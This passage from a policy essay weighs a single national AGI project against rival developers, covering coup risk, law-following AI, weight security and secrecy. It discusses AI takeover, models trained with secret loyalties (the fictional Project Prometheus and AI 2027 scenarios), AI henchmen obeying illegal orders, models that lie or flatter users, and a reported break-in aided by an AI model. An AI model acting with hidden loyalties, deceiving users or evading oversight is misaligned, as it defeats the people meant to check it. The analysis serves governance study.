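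One reader who questioned several of the paper's claims reached a similar practical conclusion. A president and a few close advisers would decide whether to have a national project, and outsiders have little chance of changing their minds. The president would probably leave the design details to lower-level officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen.

The most consequential doubt may be about how to weigh the danger of misaligned AI against that of concentrated power. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. One reader thought their whole argument depended on this estimate, because which people control AGI matters only if people control it at all. That reader didn't want the head of the Defense Department to decide humanity's fate forever, but preferred almost any human group to an AI that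 had escaped control.

Hadshar replied that centralization might be a mistake even if AI takeover were much more likely, because centralizing could intensify the race with China and so increase the risk of takeover. She also thought it wasn't obvious that a human dictatorship would be better than rule by AI, and she thought some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

Two people could agree about everything else in the paper and still reach opposite conclusions about a merger because they disagree about how likely AI takeover is. Suppose a merger reduces the risk of takeover by a fifth but adds two percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 5% expects the merger to reduce that risk by one point and should oppose it. Someone who puts it at 40% expects a reduction of eight points and should support it.

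### More projects, more chances of disaster

Another objection compared each extra AGI project to another draw from an urn, with one more chance of building a misaligned AI. It assumes that one misaligned AI does more harm than an aligned one can undo. The reader who proposed it argued that attack is easier than defence because people die easily, small groups of terrorists often succeed, and an AI might gain control just by threatening the families of a few important people. If this is right, building an aligned AI three months before someone else builds a misaligned one would not help much.

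Hadshar called the argument important but replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that a misaligned AI would be less dangerous alongside powerful aligned AIs than as the only powerful AI. Davidson compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. He expected the five to be safer because the two successful projects could share their method or use their aligned AI to test the other companies' systems, while a single project that failed would have nobody to learn from.

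The reader doubted that the successful projects would share anything, because an alignment method would be valuable property and the companies had lately shared little safety research that was useful in products. They partly narrowed their disagreement by the end of the exchange. Davidson guessed that, for the next few years, one responsible project could do more good than a careless one could do harm, but that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and could design world-ending weapons. The reader still disagreed, but was more optimistic about what experimental evidence of misalignment could do.

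If Davidson's concession is right, extra projects would be most dangerous at the stage that matters most, which strengthens the case for a single project more than it may seem to. But the danger from concentrated power would also be greater, because a single project would have no rivals when its AI was most powerful.

The reader who proposed the urn comparison applied similar arithmetic to theft. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one well-guarded project, but a 33% chance at each of three less attractive targets, their chance of at least one success against the three is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The assumption of independence is questionable here too, since one flaw in shared software could open all three projects at once. But the example usefully qualifies the one about exposure, because adding organizations that can find out about an abuse also gives spies more places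 to steal the weights.

### Whether one project would be slower

John Wentworth, another participant in the discussion, argued that the paper had missed the most important consideration, that centralization would probably slow AI progress a lot. For anyone who thinks alignment needs more time, that is a reason to merge the companies. Davidson and Hadshar had discussed bureaucracy only as something that might reduce the American lead over China. Davidson acknowledged that Wentworth was right about this and called his position reasonable. But he did not want a slowdown that also made people less competent, because he thought getting through the arrival of AGI safely would take skilful work.

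There is little historical evidence that centralizing research slows progress. The Manhattan Project isn't a useful precedent, because hardly anyone in the West had been spending money on a bomb before it, so there was little to merge. Fusion power was a better precedent raised in the discussion. Many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s, until supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government money for about half a century, and progress slowed. A sceptic answered that the materials, magnets and electronics of the time weren't good enough, so the difficulty of fusion may have caused the centralization. Someone else estimated that about half of the new private fusion companies use non-tokamak designs from the 1960s, which suggests that the central programme neglected some options. But fusion is only one case, and nobody can say how fast it would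 have advanced without centralization.

Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on Forethought's paper, expected a single project to slow AI development because it would probably make worse everyday decisions than the best of several competing companies. O'Rourke argued that a project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, promotion, data, software and which experiments to run, and that a badly run organization with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. Hadshar tentatively agreed, but said she might change her mind if a merged project had far more computing power. Another reader guessed that centralization would speed up AI on balance.

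Hadshar accepted that a single project would also be easier to pause, because fewer people would have to agree. If researchers found early signs that a model was scheming against them, the project could stop and investigate without a competitor overtaking it. But the same few people could decide to carry on, and no other American company could show that stopping was practical. A licensing authority could also order several companies to pause without merging them.

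### How the authors' views have shifted

The March 2025 update did not change the verdict. The reader who had proposed the urn comparison later asked Davidson whether his views had changed. By then, several companies had released capable models that lied blatantly, and many customers, including the reader, had used them anyway. This counted against the hope that customers would force companies to compete on safety. OpenAI had withdrawn a version of its 4o model that flattered users too much. But customers can push back only against faults they notice, and a secretly misaligned model might behave well in everyday use.

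Davidson agreed but adjusted his view only slightly, because he didn't think an ordinary government-led project would do much better. He did think a well-designed one under responsible leaders could do far better. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

The two invented calculations, about exposure and the urn, show how someone could hold both views. Suppose again that each rival has an independent 30% chance of exposing an abuse, and that each project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding a second project raises the chance of exposure from zero to 30%, and the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 19%. Adding a sixth raises the chance of exposure by only about 7 points, to 83%, and the chance of catastrophe by about 6 points, to 47%. Most of the protection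 comes from the first few rivals, while each new project adds almost as much danger as the one before. The best number of projects depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than an undetected abuse, and someone who thinks it is vastly worse might still prefer a single project.

In January 2026 Forethought published a series of notes on international projects, most of them from research it did not plan to continue. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively favours a coalition of democratic countries with at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. This conflicts somewhat with the earlier paper, since such a coalition would also remove rival developers. MacAskill accepts that the coalition could lead to more concentration and abuse of power than well-regulated private companies would. His answer is that no single country should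 control the result, a condition that a purely American project could not meet.

He has also grown more hesitant about the idea since first drafting the note, he writes in a footnote to another copy of it, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less dramatically than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

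## How a president or project leader could capture the project

A purely American project would leave one government in control of AGI, so much would depend on the checks inside that government. Aschenbrenner trusts those checks, pointing out that the military could already seize power and doesn't, partly because generals refuse illegal orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse.

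Some AI safety researchers worry about AI that outperforms top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Someone with such AI might stage a sudden coup. A president could also gradually remove checks and balances from inside the political system, a process political scientists call backsliding. Both are extreme forms of executive capture, in which a president, official or project leader uses a public project for personal or factional ends.

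### Why leaders need people who could refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. An officer who thinks most colleagues will refuse has little reason to join a plot.

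Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if everyone who has to carry it out complies, and each person has a 90% chance of complying. With 20 people, the order succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If obedient AI takes over all but three of the jobs, the order succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9³). Real people influence each other, and a leader can pick loyalists, so the true odds would differ. But the example shows that even people who usually comply can be a strong check if there are enough of them.

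With AI, the decision whether to obey an order would also be made earlier, during training. A thousand people would each decide separately, whereas a thousand copies of one model would mostly respond alike to the same order. If developers had trained the model to refuse it, the leader would lose the help of all thousand copies at once.

People have legal reasons to refuse as well as moral ones. A soldier must disobey an order to commit murder, and an official who wilfully violates someone's constitutional rights can go to prison. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems face no such threat. They call an AI system an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to its boss and treats the law only as a possible source of trouble for that boss. It would obey the law when it predicted that the harm to its boss from getting caught would outweigh the benefit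 of the crime.

Victims could also lose their legal remedies. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine that a prisoner needs to keep his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the staff it deceived meant no harm, and some states are immune from such suits.

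Workers outside government can resist a coup by striking, but a strike achieves little if AI can do their jobs. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would also have less reason to care whether citizens prospered, a problem already seen in countries that depend on oil revenue.

### Three risk factors in a national project

Forethought identifies three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup. The most visible is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one scenario, a military buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander in chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without making clear which comes first, so they will carry out some illegal orders even though nobody intended to build an army for a coup.

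A national project would make such pressure harder to resist. The president would buy the AI, head the agencies that supervised it and perhaps, through a government laboratory, employ the people who trained it. If told to make the robots put the president's orders above the law, a contractor could refuse more easily than a government laboratory could.

The project's leader is more likely than the president to give AI systems secret loyalties, because the leader is closer to the technical work. Building a secret loyalty into a major AI system currently takes a lot of technical work, so colleagues would probably notice. This protection weakens as AI takes over the research. Researchers have already built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but in April 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

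In its fictional example, the US government merges frontier AI development into a national project in 2030. Nathan Reeves, who leads Project Prometheus, gradually replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has every later system made secretly loyal to himself. Outside testers find nothing because the project is far ahead of everyone else and has no rivals to check its work. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. Because the president is the victim in this scenario, it gives presidents a selfish reason to want checks on the people who run such a project.

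The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, which means that a few people can use far better AI than everyone else. Forethought calculates that if AI matches the human brain's efficiency by 2030, one developer could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. The efficiency assumption is doubtful, but even a thousandth of that workforce would far outnumber the staff of Congress and the courts.

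A project's leaders could defend keeping its AI to themselves, because models that can design weapons or break into computers are dangerous to share. A president could also demand access on national security grounds. Congress, the opposition and the press might then not know how much better the administration's AI was than theirs.

The three risk factors reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask the AI for advice on getting loyal AI into the military, and a project leader could use openly loyal AI to create secretly loyal systems. Heads of private companies could do much of this too, but Forethought thinks the danger is significantly higher when only one project is at the frontier.

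### What a president could do within the law

A president could gain much of this control without giving an illegal order. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the main limits on presidential power have always been practical. The federal government has nearly 3 million employees in about 400 agencies, and even a diligent president can follow only perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Career officials can delay instructions, misread them or quietly resist.

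In his account, AI would let a president overcome this. An administration could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and use it to check every memo against his preferences. The model could even supply an opinion for him on a wetlands permit rule he had never heard of. Under the unitary executive theory, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must control everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make such control feasible for the first time, and asks the theory's supporters whether bureaucratic friction might be protecting the country from tyranny.

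Rozenshtein's evidence that this has begun is modest. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation, and the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model from Meta to sort the replies. It later used AI to assess whether employees' work was essential. Rozenshtein notes that the same technology could be used to search all their messages for signs of disloyalty, but using AI to sort emails is still far from using it to run an agency.

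He also describes four ways in which AI would extend what presidents can do, whether or not they control every official.

Congress has written thousands of criminal laws, often with harsh penalties, on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor violations. AI could flag every violation, such as every overstayed visa, and a president could say that he was only enforcing what Congress had passed. Enforcement would still need judges and detention space, so it would probably fall well short of perfect. But to harass opponents, a president would need only enough evidence of minor offences to choose from.

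The government could also use AI to flood the public with messages tailored to each reader, and the First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech. In national security, AI that nobody can fully explain would operate behind official secrecy. AI-driven attacks from abroad could keep the country in a permanent state of emergency. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force in October 2025.

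Rozenshtein expects courts to defer to presidents in emergencies and cited Trump's emergency tariffs as an example, but the Supreme Court later struck down the core of them. Judges can still stop a president who relies on an emergency law, at least when the people harmed, such as importers, know about the harm and have time to sue.

Another of his scenarios suggests that AI might not strengthen the president personally. At 3:47 one morning, a military AI system detects a foreign intrusion into the electrical grid and disables the other country's military networks within three minutes. The president learns of it at breakfast. She formally holds the authority, but whoever set the system's rules in advance made the decision.

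Rozenshtein says none of this requires AGI. A national project would give the government a much more capable system, and if it were the only project, nobody outside the government would have one as capable.

### From a lawful emergency to an unlawful order

Rozenshtein imagines how an AI emergency might start, and O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president using military AI to commit a crime. The two scenarios can form one sequence, with a national project supplying the AI.

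The scenario begins when a foreign government uses AI to attack American infrastructure. Within hours, the president invokes emergency powers and the Defense Production Act, and AI starts monitoring network traffic and screening payments. The attack ends after 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. Congress could end the emergency if it had the votes to override a veto, but either house could more easily refuse to pass new funding. Someone whose payment was blocked could sue. Officers and engineers would have little reason to resist, because so far the president has acted lawfully and the threat was real.

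Next, the administration puts AI into the military chain of command, though many human officers remain. AI advisers help the president, and some can pass orders directly to the forces. The purpose is reasonable, since the president might not be able to reach the defence secretary in a crisis.

More people could prevent an abuse before the system is deployed than at any later stage. Before funding the system, Congress could ask how it would respond to an illegal order. The engineers would know whether they had trained it to put the law or the president first, and could object, resign or tell Congress. Officers could insist that orders still pass through them. Courts would be less useful, because a judge might rule that nobody could sue until someone had been harmed. But soon after a foreign attack, anyone who objected would have to explain why a theoretical danger justified delaying the system.

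In this scenario, President Palmer is losing the 2032 election to Senator Stephens but would do much better against his running mate. She then uses an AI adviser to secretly give a team of military AI agents an unlawful order to assassinate Stephens. The agents crash his campaign bus and disguise their involvement.

A human officer would have had a legal duty to disobey, even if Palmer were immune from prosecution. (Some Supreme Court justices feared that a 2024 ruling gives presidents such immunity, but other lawyers dispute that reading.) In this story, no officer receives the order, and Congress and the courts don't know about it. The only protection left is whatever the engineers built in earlier, such as training the agents to refuse or to alert someone.

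The truth might not come out afterwards. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, note that the public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because employees or officers spoke up. AI systems would by default keep the government's secrets, and investigators might struggle to trace an attack to those systems. It would be too late for courts to prevent the crime, though they could still punish it. If the evidence did emerge, Congress could impeach Palmer, and the remaining human officers could refuse her next order.

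The case shows how an abuse could happen, but it is not evidence of how often one would. O'Keefe and colleagues say they do not claim that AI agents would increase lawbreaking overall. Palmer also takes a considerable risk, because she has to trust that the AI will obey and that nobody will read its records.

### The oversight committee in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, a committee controls the AI instead of one person. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that the leading company, OpenBrain, has a dangerous AI system that may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after employees protest. It then expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

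*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the one where humans keep control, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain shuts down the dangerous system later, after researchers gather more evidence against it. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders could have fought this in court, but they cooperate in exchange for a place in the project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

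At first it is unclear whose orders the AI should follow, though the document describing its intended behaviour seems to give the company's leaders final authority. Several members fantasize about taking over the world, but none tries, partly because they fear their allies or the AI would betray them. Researchers can also read the AI's reasoning, which makes a secret loyalty easier to detect.

The members therefore agree to restrain each other. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's intended behaviour, and the committee's orders outrank any individual leader's. Every member can read the records of how the others use the AI, so none of them can secretly ask it for help against the rest.

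The 2028 election tests these rules, because the AI could be the world's best campaign adviser and the president's allies outnumber the opposition candidate's supporters on the committee. The committee gives both major parties the same access to the AI. Some members do so on principle, but members also fear that someone will leak the truth if they don't. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins the election easily.

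Equal access makes the election look fairer than it is. Before the vice president's nomination, OpenBrain releases a public version of its AI with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. The restrictions protect committee members from each other much better than they protect everyone else.

A summary of AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending gives senior company and government officials "power over the fate of humanity". In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author guesses that if alignment succeeds, power will by default go to a few dozen people at most, who will be "too divided to be crushingly dictatorial". Their division is a fragile protection, since one faction could win a majority or drive out its opponents. AI 2027 does not recommend this ending, but presents it as the most likely way for humans to stay in control after the scenario's earlier events.

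The good outcome in the story depends in large part on employees who protest, committee members who distrust each other, and people who might talk to reporters. A president who appointed only loyalists, or replaced most of the staff with AI, would weaken all of these checks. The story also isn't evidence that a real committee would behave as well as the one it describes.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

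If AI replaces people who could refuse illegal orders, developers could train it to refuse them too. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which would serve its user loyally but only within the law. Under their proposal, the government could not use AI agents in certain roles unless the agents had been shown to follow the law rigorously. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say agents must obey the law even when users tell them to break it.

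Ordinary alignment would not be enough, since it only makes AI do what its user wants. Developers could instead give the AI their own moral values, but citizens who disagreed would reasonably object. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law is a more legitimate standard. Earlier scholars doubted that programmers could translate laws into code, but language models can read laws directly.

The government could also ban AI from sensitive work. The researchers are sceptical of such a ban because citizens would miss out on better services, rival countries would probably use AI anyway, and officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise systems that humans can't.

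In the Palmer case, law-following agents would refuse to kill the senator but would still monitor payments during the emergency, because the monitoring order was lawful. Most of Rozenshtein's concerns are about powers that presidents already have or that courts might allow, so an AI system that followed the law perfectly could still help a president accumulate power. Forethought adds that some steps towards a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, may not be clearly illegal.

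Someone also has to decide what the law means when people disagree. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, those people gain enormous influence. If it accepts every ruling of a court or committee, that body could use the AI to seize power, whereas today the army would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government. If the AI relies only on the text of the law, someone may find a loophole. Forethought has no complete answer, and mainly recommends testing the AI on as many unusual cases as possible before anyone relies on it.

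The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how this could happen. Hegseth demanded AI for "any lawful use". That seems compatible with AI that refuses only unlawful orders, but an administration could insist that its own lawyers decide what is lawful. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the Justice Department office that advises presidents needs reform to prevent it from issuing biased legal opinions that approve harmful uses of AI.

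Law-following AI is still mainly a research programme. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports their ideas without seeking a consensus. Open questions include whether government AI could automatically obey court orders or report abuses to Congress.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

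Governments may adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen soon. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter concede that government is "famously slow and clumsy" with software, and that as of May 2026 AI had not fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. Armies are also cautious about machines that might misidentify a target or stop working in battle. A coup plotter would have the same worry, because faulty robots could make the coup fail in public.

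Forethought replies that military competition will push armies to automate, especially if millions of AI researchers are improving weapons quickly and a rival is doing the same. It adds that a plotter would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. These replies are more plausible for a country that feels close to war than for one at peace. Slow military adoption also does little to stop a project leader with exclusive access, who might have powerful AI long before the army used it.

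The American system also divides power between the federal government and the states, which is a serious obstacle to a sudden coup. States run elections, employ their own police and prosecutors, and have National Guard units that normally answer to governors. A president who controlled every federal AI system would still face 50 state governments that could refuse to cooperate, and voters who could remove him.

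Federalism may be less of an obstacle to democratic backsliding. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses superior AI to win landslide elections and bring selective lawsuits against opponents, and dissolves the legislature only when few checks remain. Presidents can also call the National Guard into federal service. If there were only one frontier project, state governments would have to get their best AI from the administration they were trying to resist. Federalism would protect the country better if states could buy equally good AI elsewhere.

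Sceptics can fairly say that the argument depends on scenarios. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" without giving a probability. Long scenarios also feel more convincing than they should. If a scenario requires five developments in a row, each with an even chance, the chance of all five is about 3% (0.5⁵).

But there are several routes to a coup. If ten independent routes each had those odds, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27%. Real routes share many steps, so the combined chance would be lower. These figures are invented, and they mainly show how much the answer depends on guesses about the number of routes and the odds of each step.

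Coups have been rare in stable democracies partly because plotters needed many willing soldiers, so this reassuring record may be a poor guide if AI reduces the number they need. The claim that it would do so doesn't depend on any particular scenario, but it is much harder to predict whether anyone would take advantage. Forethought suspects that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. A national project could create that opportunity for a president who had never planned a coup, which makes it more important to prevent one from arising.

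### Models released only to selected users

Exclusive access became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, who could use the model for defence. Those partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

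Supporters of this approach say it gives defenders time to repair important systems before attackers get similar AI. Forethought had made a similar recommendation a year earlier, to share hacking capabilities first with the people who secure critical systems and monitor how they use them. An immediate public release would have let far more small groups attempt targeted disruption during a political crisis.

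Critics object that a private company decided whose systems deserved protection, without any agreed rules or democratic accountability. Governments without access had to depend on an American company to defend their own networks. Anyone planning a coup might also try to pressure or infiltrate the company, because it controls the list of users. These objections apply even if Anthropic chose its partners well.

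The restrictions did not cover the whole family of models for long. By the summer, the public could use Fable 5, a safeguarded version of the later Mythos 5. Anthropic's competitors were also likely to build comparable models, so the company could not expect to keep control of such capabilities for long.

A national project would face the same choice with less pressure to widen access. Officials who answered to the president would decide whether state election offices, opposition parties, courts and newspapers could use the project's best AI to protect themselves. The officials might have good security reasons to refuse, and no American competitor could offer those groups an equally capable model.

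## What secrecy does to oversight

A national AGI project would have a good reason for secrecy, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the finished system, unlike a stolen weapon design, which still has to be built. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization with long ties to US national security, compared the costs of training a model and running a stolen one in a study of how to protect weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and the thief could ignore the developer's restrictions.

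Secrecy measures meant to keep out spies can also keep out legislators, judges, scientists and reporters, sometimes more effectively than they keep out spies. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from nearly all of Congress, but Soviet spies still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

### What companies can defend against

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and government specialists, and defined five levels of protection for model weights. Each level should stop a more capable attacker than the one below it.

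| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard |
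| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers of security |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a leading state that made theft a top priority.

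Companies have not moved far up the scale since. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in its own risk report that August, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and had added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

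In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). A break-in doesn't necessarily give attackers access to the model weights. But this operation was much smaller than the level 4 operations that RAND thinks leading states can each run more than 100 times a year.

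The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for level 5 protection by 2028 or 2029 and focuses on the buildings, hardware and staff that take years to arrange. Aschenbrenner expects a government project by 2027 or 2028, so the project might begin before any US site could protect it at that level.

Weights do have one weakness from a thief's point of view, which is that the files are enormous. A developer can fit hardware that limits how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy out, which gives the guards time to notice. (RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits would work without crippling legitimate use.)

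A training method is harder to secure, because someone may be able to explain it in a conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's five security levels to this kind of knowledge. They note that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given result. The experts they consulted worried most about people, such as employees who say too much at conferences and recruits planted by a rival.

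Their main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments. At level 3 the compartments get codewords and their own nondisclosure agreements. At level 4 the organization reviews what its staff publish, restricts their foreign travel, requires them to report relationships, and plants false information to trace leaks. At level 5 researchers need clearances or an equivalent, may have to live on site, and never work in more than one of the top compartments. This limits how much a spy in one compartment could steal, but it might also keep an honest employee there from seeing the full extent of an abuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection as early as level 2, so a secure organization needn't treat everyone who reports wrongdoing as a threat.

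Guarding a model's weights and methods doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on that model's answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way since late 2024. A national project could prevent distillation by not selling its best model to anyone, but that would leave courts, newspapers and state governments with worse AI than the president's.

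### Whether one project is easier to protect

Merging the companies could make the weights either easier or harder to protect. Forethought says a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and might start earlier, before the defences were ready.

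Some security weaknesses increase with the number of organizations, and others with the number of employees and buildings. If a merged project grew much larger than the separate companies combined, spies could have more people to recruit and more buildings to break into.

Forethought thinks a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, but it is unsure whether theft would become less likely, because the motive would also grow. It expects a merger of American companies to protect better against weaker thieves than against China. Better defences may shut out a criminal gang, which gains no new abilities from the merger, but China could respond with a bigger operation. This poses a problem for Aschenbrenner's security argument for a project, which is mostly about China.

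The government might also protect several projects at once. It could provide the security itself, or set strict standards and let companies decide whether AGI profits would justify the cost of meeting them. Better technology could lower that cost. Davidson and Hadshar, who are not security experts, believe the government would be able and willing to do this.

The defence industry gives them some support, because Boeing, Lockheed Martin and other rivals all hold military secrets under common federal rules. But the example isn't entirely reassuring, since in 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal military aircraft data from American contractors, including Boeing. Government custody is no guarantee either, as hacking tools that belonged to the NSA and the CIA appeared online in 2016 and 2017.

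The think tank IFP has proposed a national "AI security sprint" towards level 5, covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. None of that requires the companies to merge. The case for a single project would be much stronger if the country could build only one level 5 site in time. Nobody has shown this, though the long construction times make it possible.

### What classification does to each overseer

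Under the executive order on classified information, officials can classify only what the government owns or controls, or what someone has produced for it. Most of a private company's research therefore can't be classified today. A government contract could allow officials to classify much of it, and researchers who disclosed it could then face prison, not just the lawsuit they risk now. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a crime or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check whether officials comply.

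Congress would probably be told something about a secret AGI project, but the information might reach only a few members. A president must report covert operations to the intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight members: the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the two committees. The Pentagon can similarly tell only the leaders of the defence committees about its most sensitive programmes.

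After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration gave Congress only restricted briefings about an NSA programme that monitored some Americans' international communications without warrants. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued.

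A briefing on AGI would be harder to judge than one on wiretaps. Officials could assure a senator that the AI refuses illegal orders, and the senator would have nobody else to ask how they had tested that claim.

The government can withhold evidence from courts by claiming that it contains state secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilian engineers had died when a bomber crashed during a test of secret equipment, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little or nothing about the equipment.

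People also have to show that a secret programme has harmed them before they can challenge it in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against an NSA surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who sued couldn't prove that anyone was watching them. That June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that included an order for the phone records of Verizon's customers. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled, in a new case, that Congress had never authorized that collection. This case could succeed because the leak had supplied the proof. Someone picked out for investigation by a classified AI system would also struggle to prove it, and the system is unlikely to leak the evidence.

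Outside scientists now test commercial models and publish what they find. They couldn't do this with a classified model unless the government gave them security clearances, which it can withdraw. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the energy secretary voided that decision because the process had been unfair. Many researchers at frontier companies are foreign nationals, who would struggle to get a clearance.

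A mild version of this problem already exists. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on December 2, 2026, that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. The companies have a strong reason not to publish them, because foreign agencies are storing intercepted messages in the hope of reading them later. But this secrecy means outside cryptographers must take the warning largely on trust.

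Reporters depend on insiders to learn about secret programmes, and even a reporter with sources may hold back. The New York Times delayed its story on the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme for about a year after the administration asked it not to publish.

The sources take the greatest risk. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to give certain defence secrets to people who aren't entitled to them, and courts have not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, took his concerns about waste and unlawful surveillance to people inside the agency, then to the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff, and finally to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. The case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, but he had already lost his career. Colleagues who watched this would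 have learned to keep quiet, even if the law protected whistleblowers.

### The conflict between security and accountability

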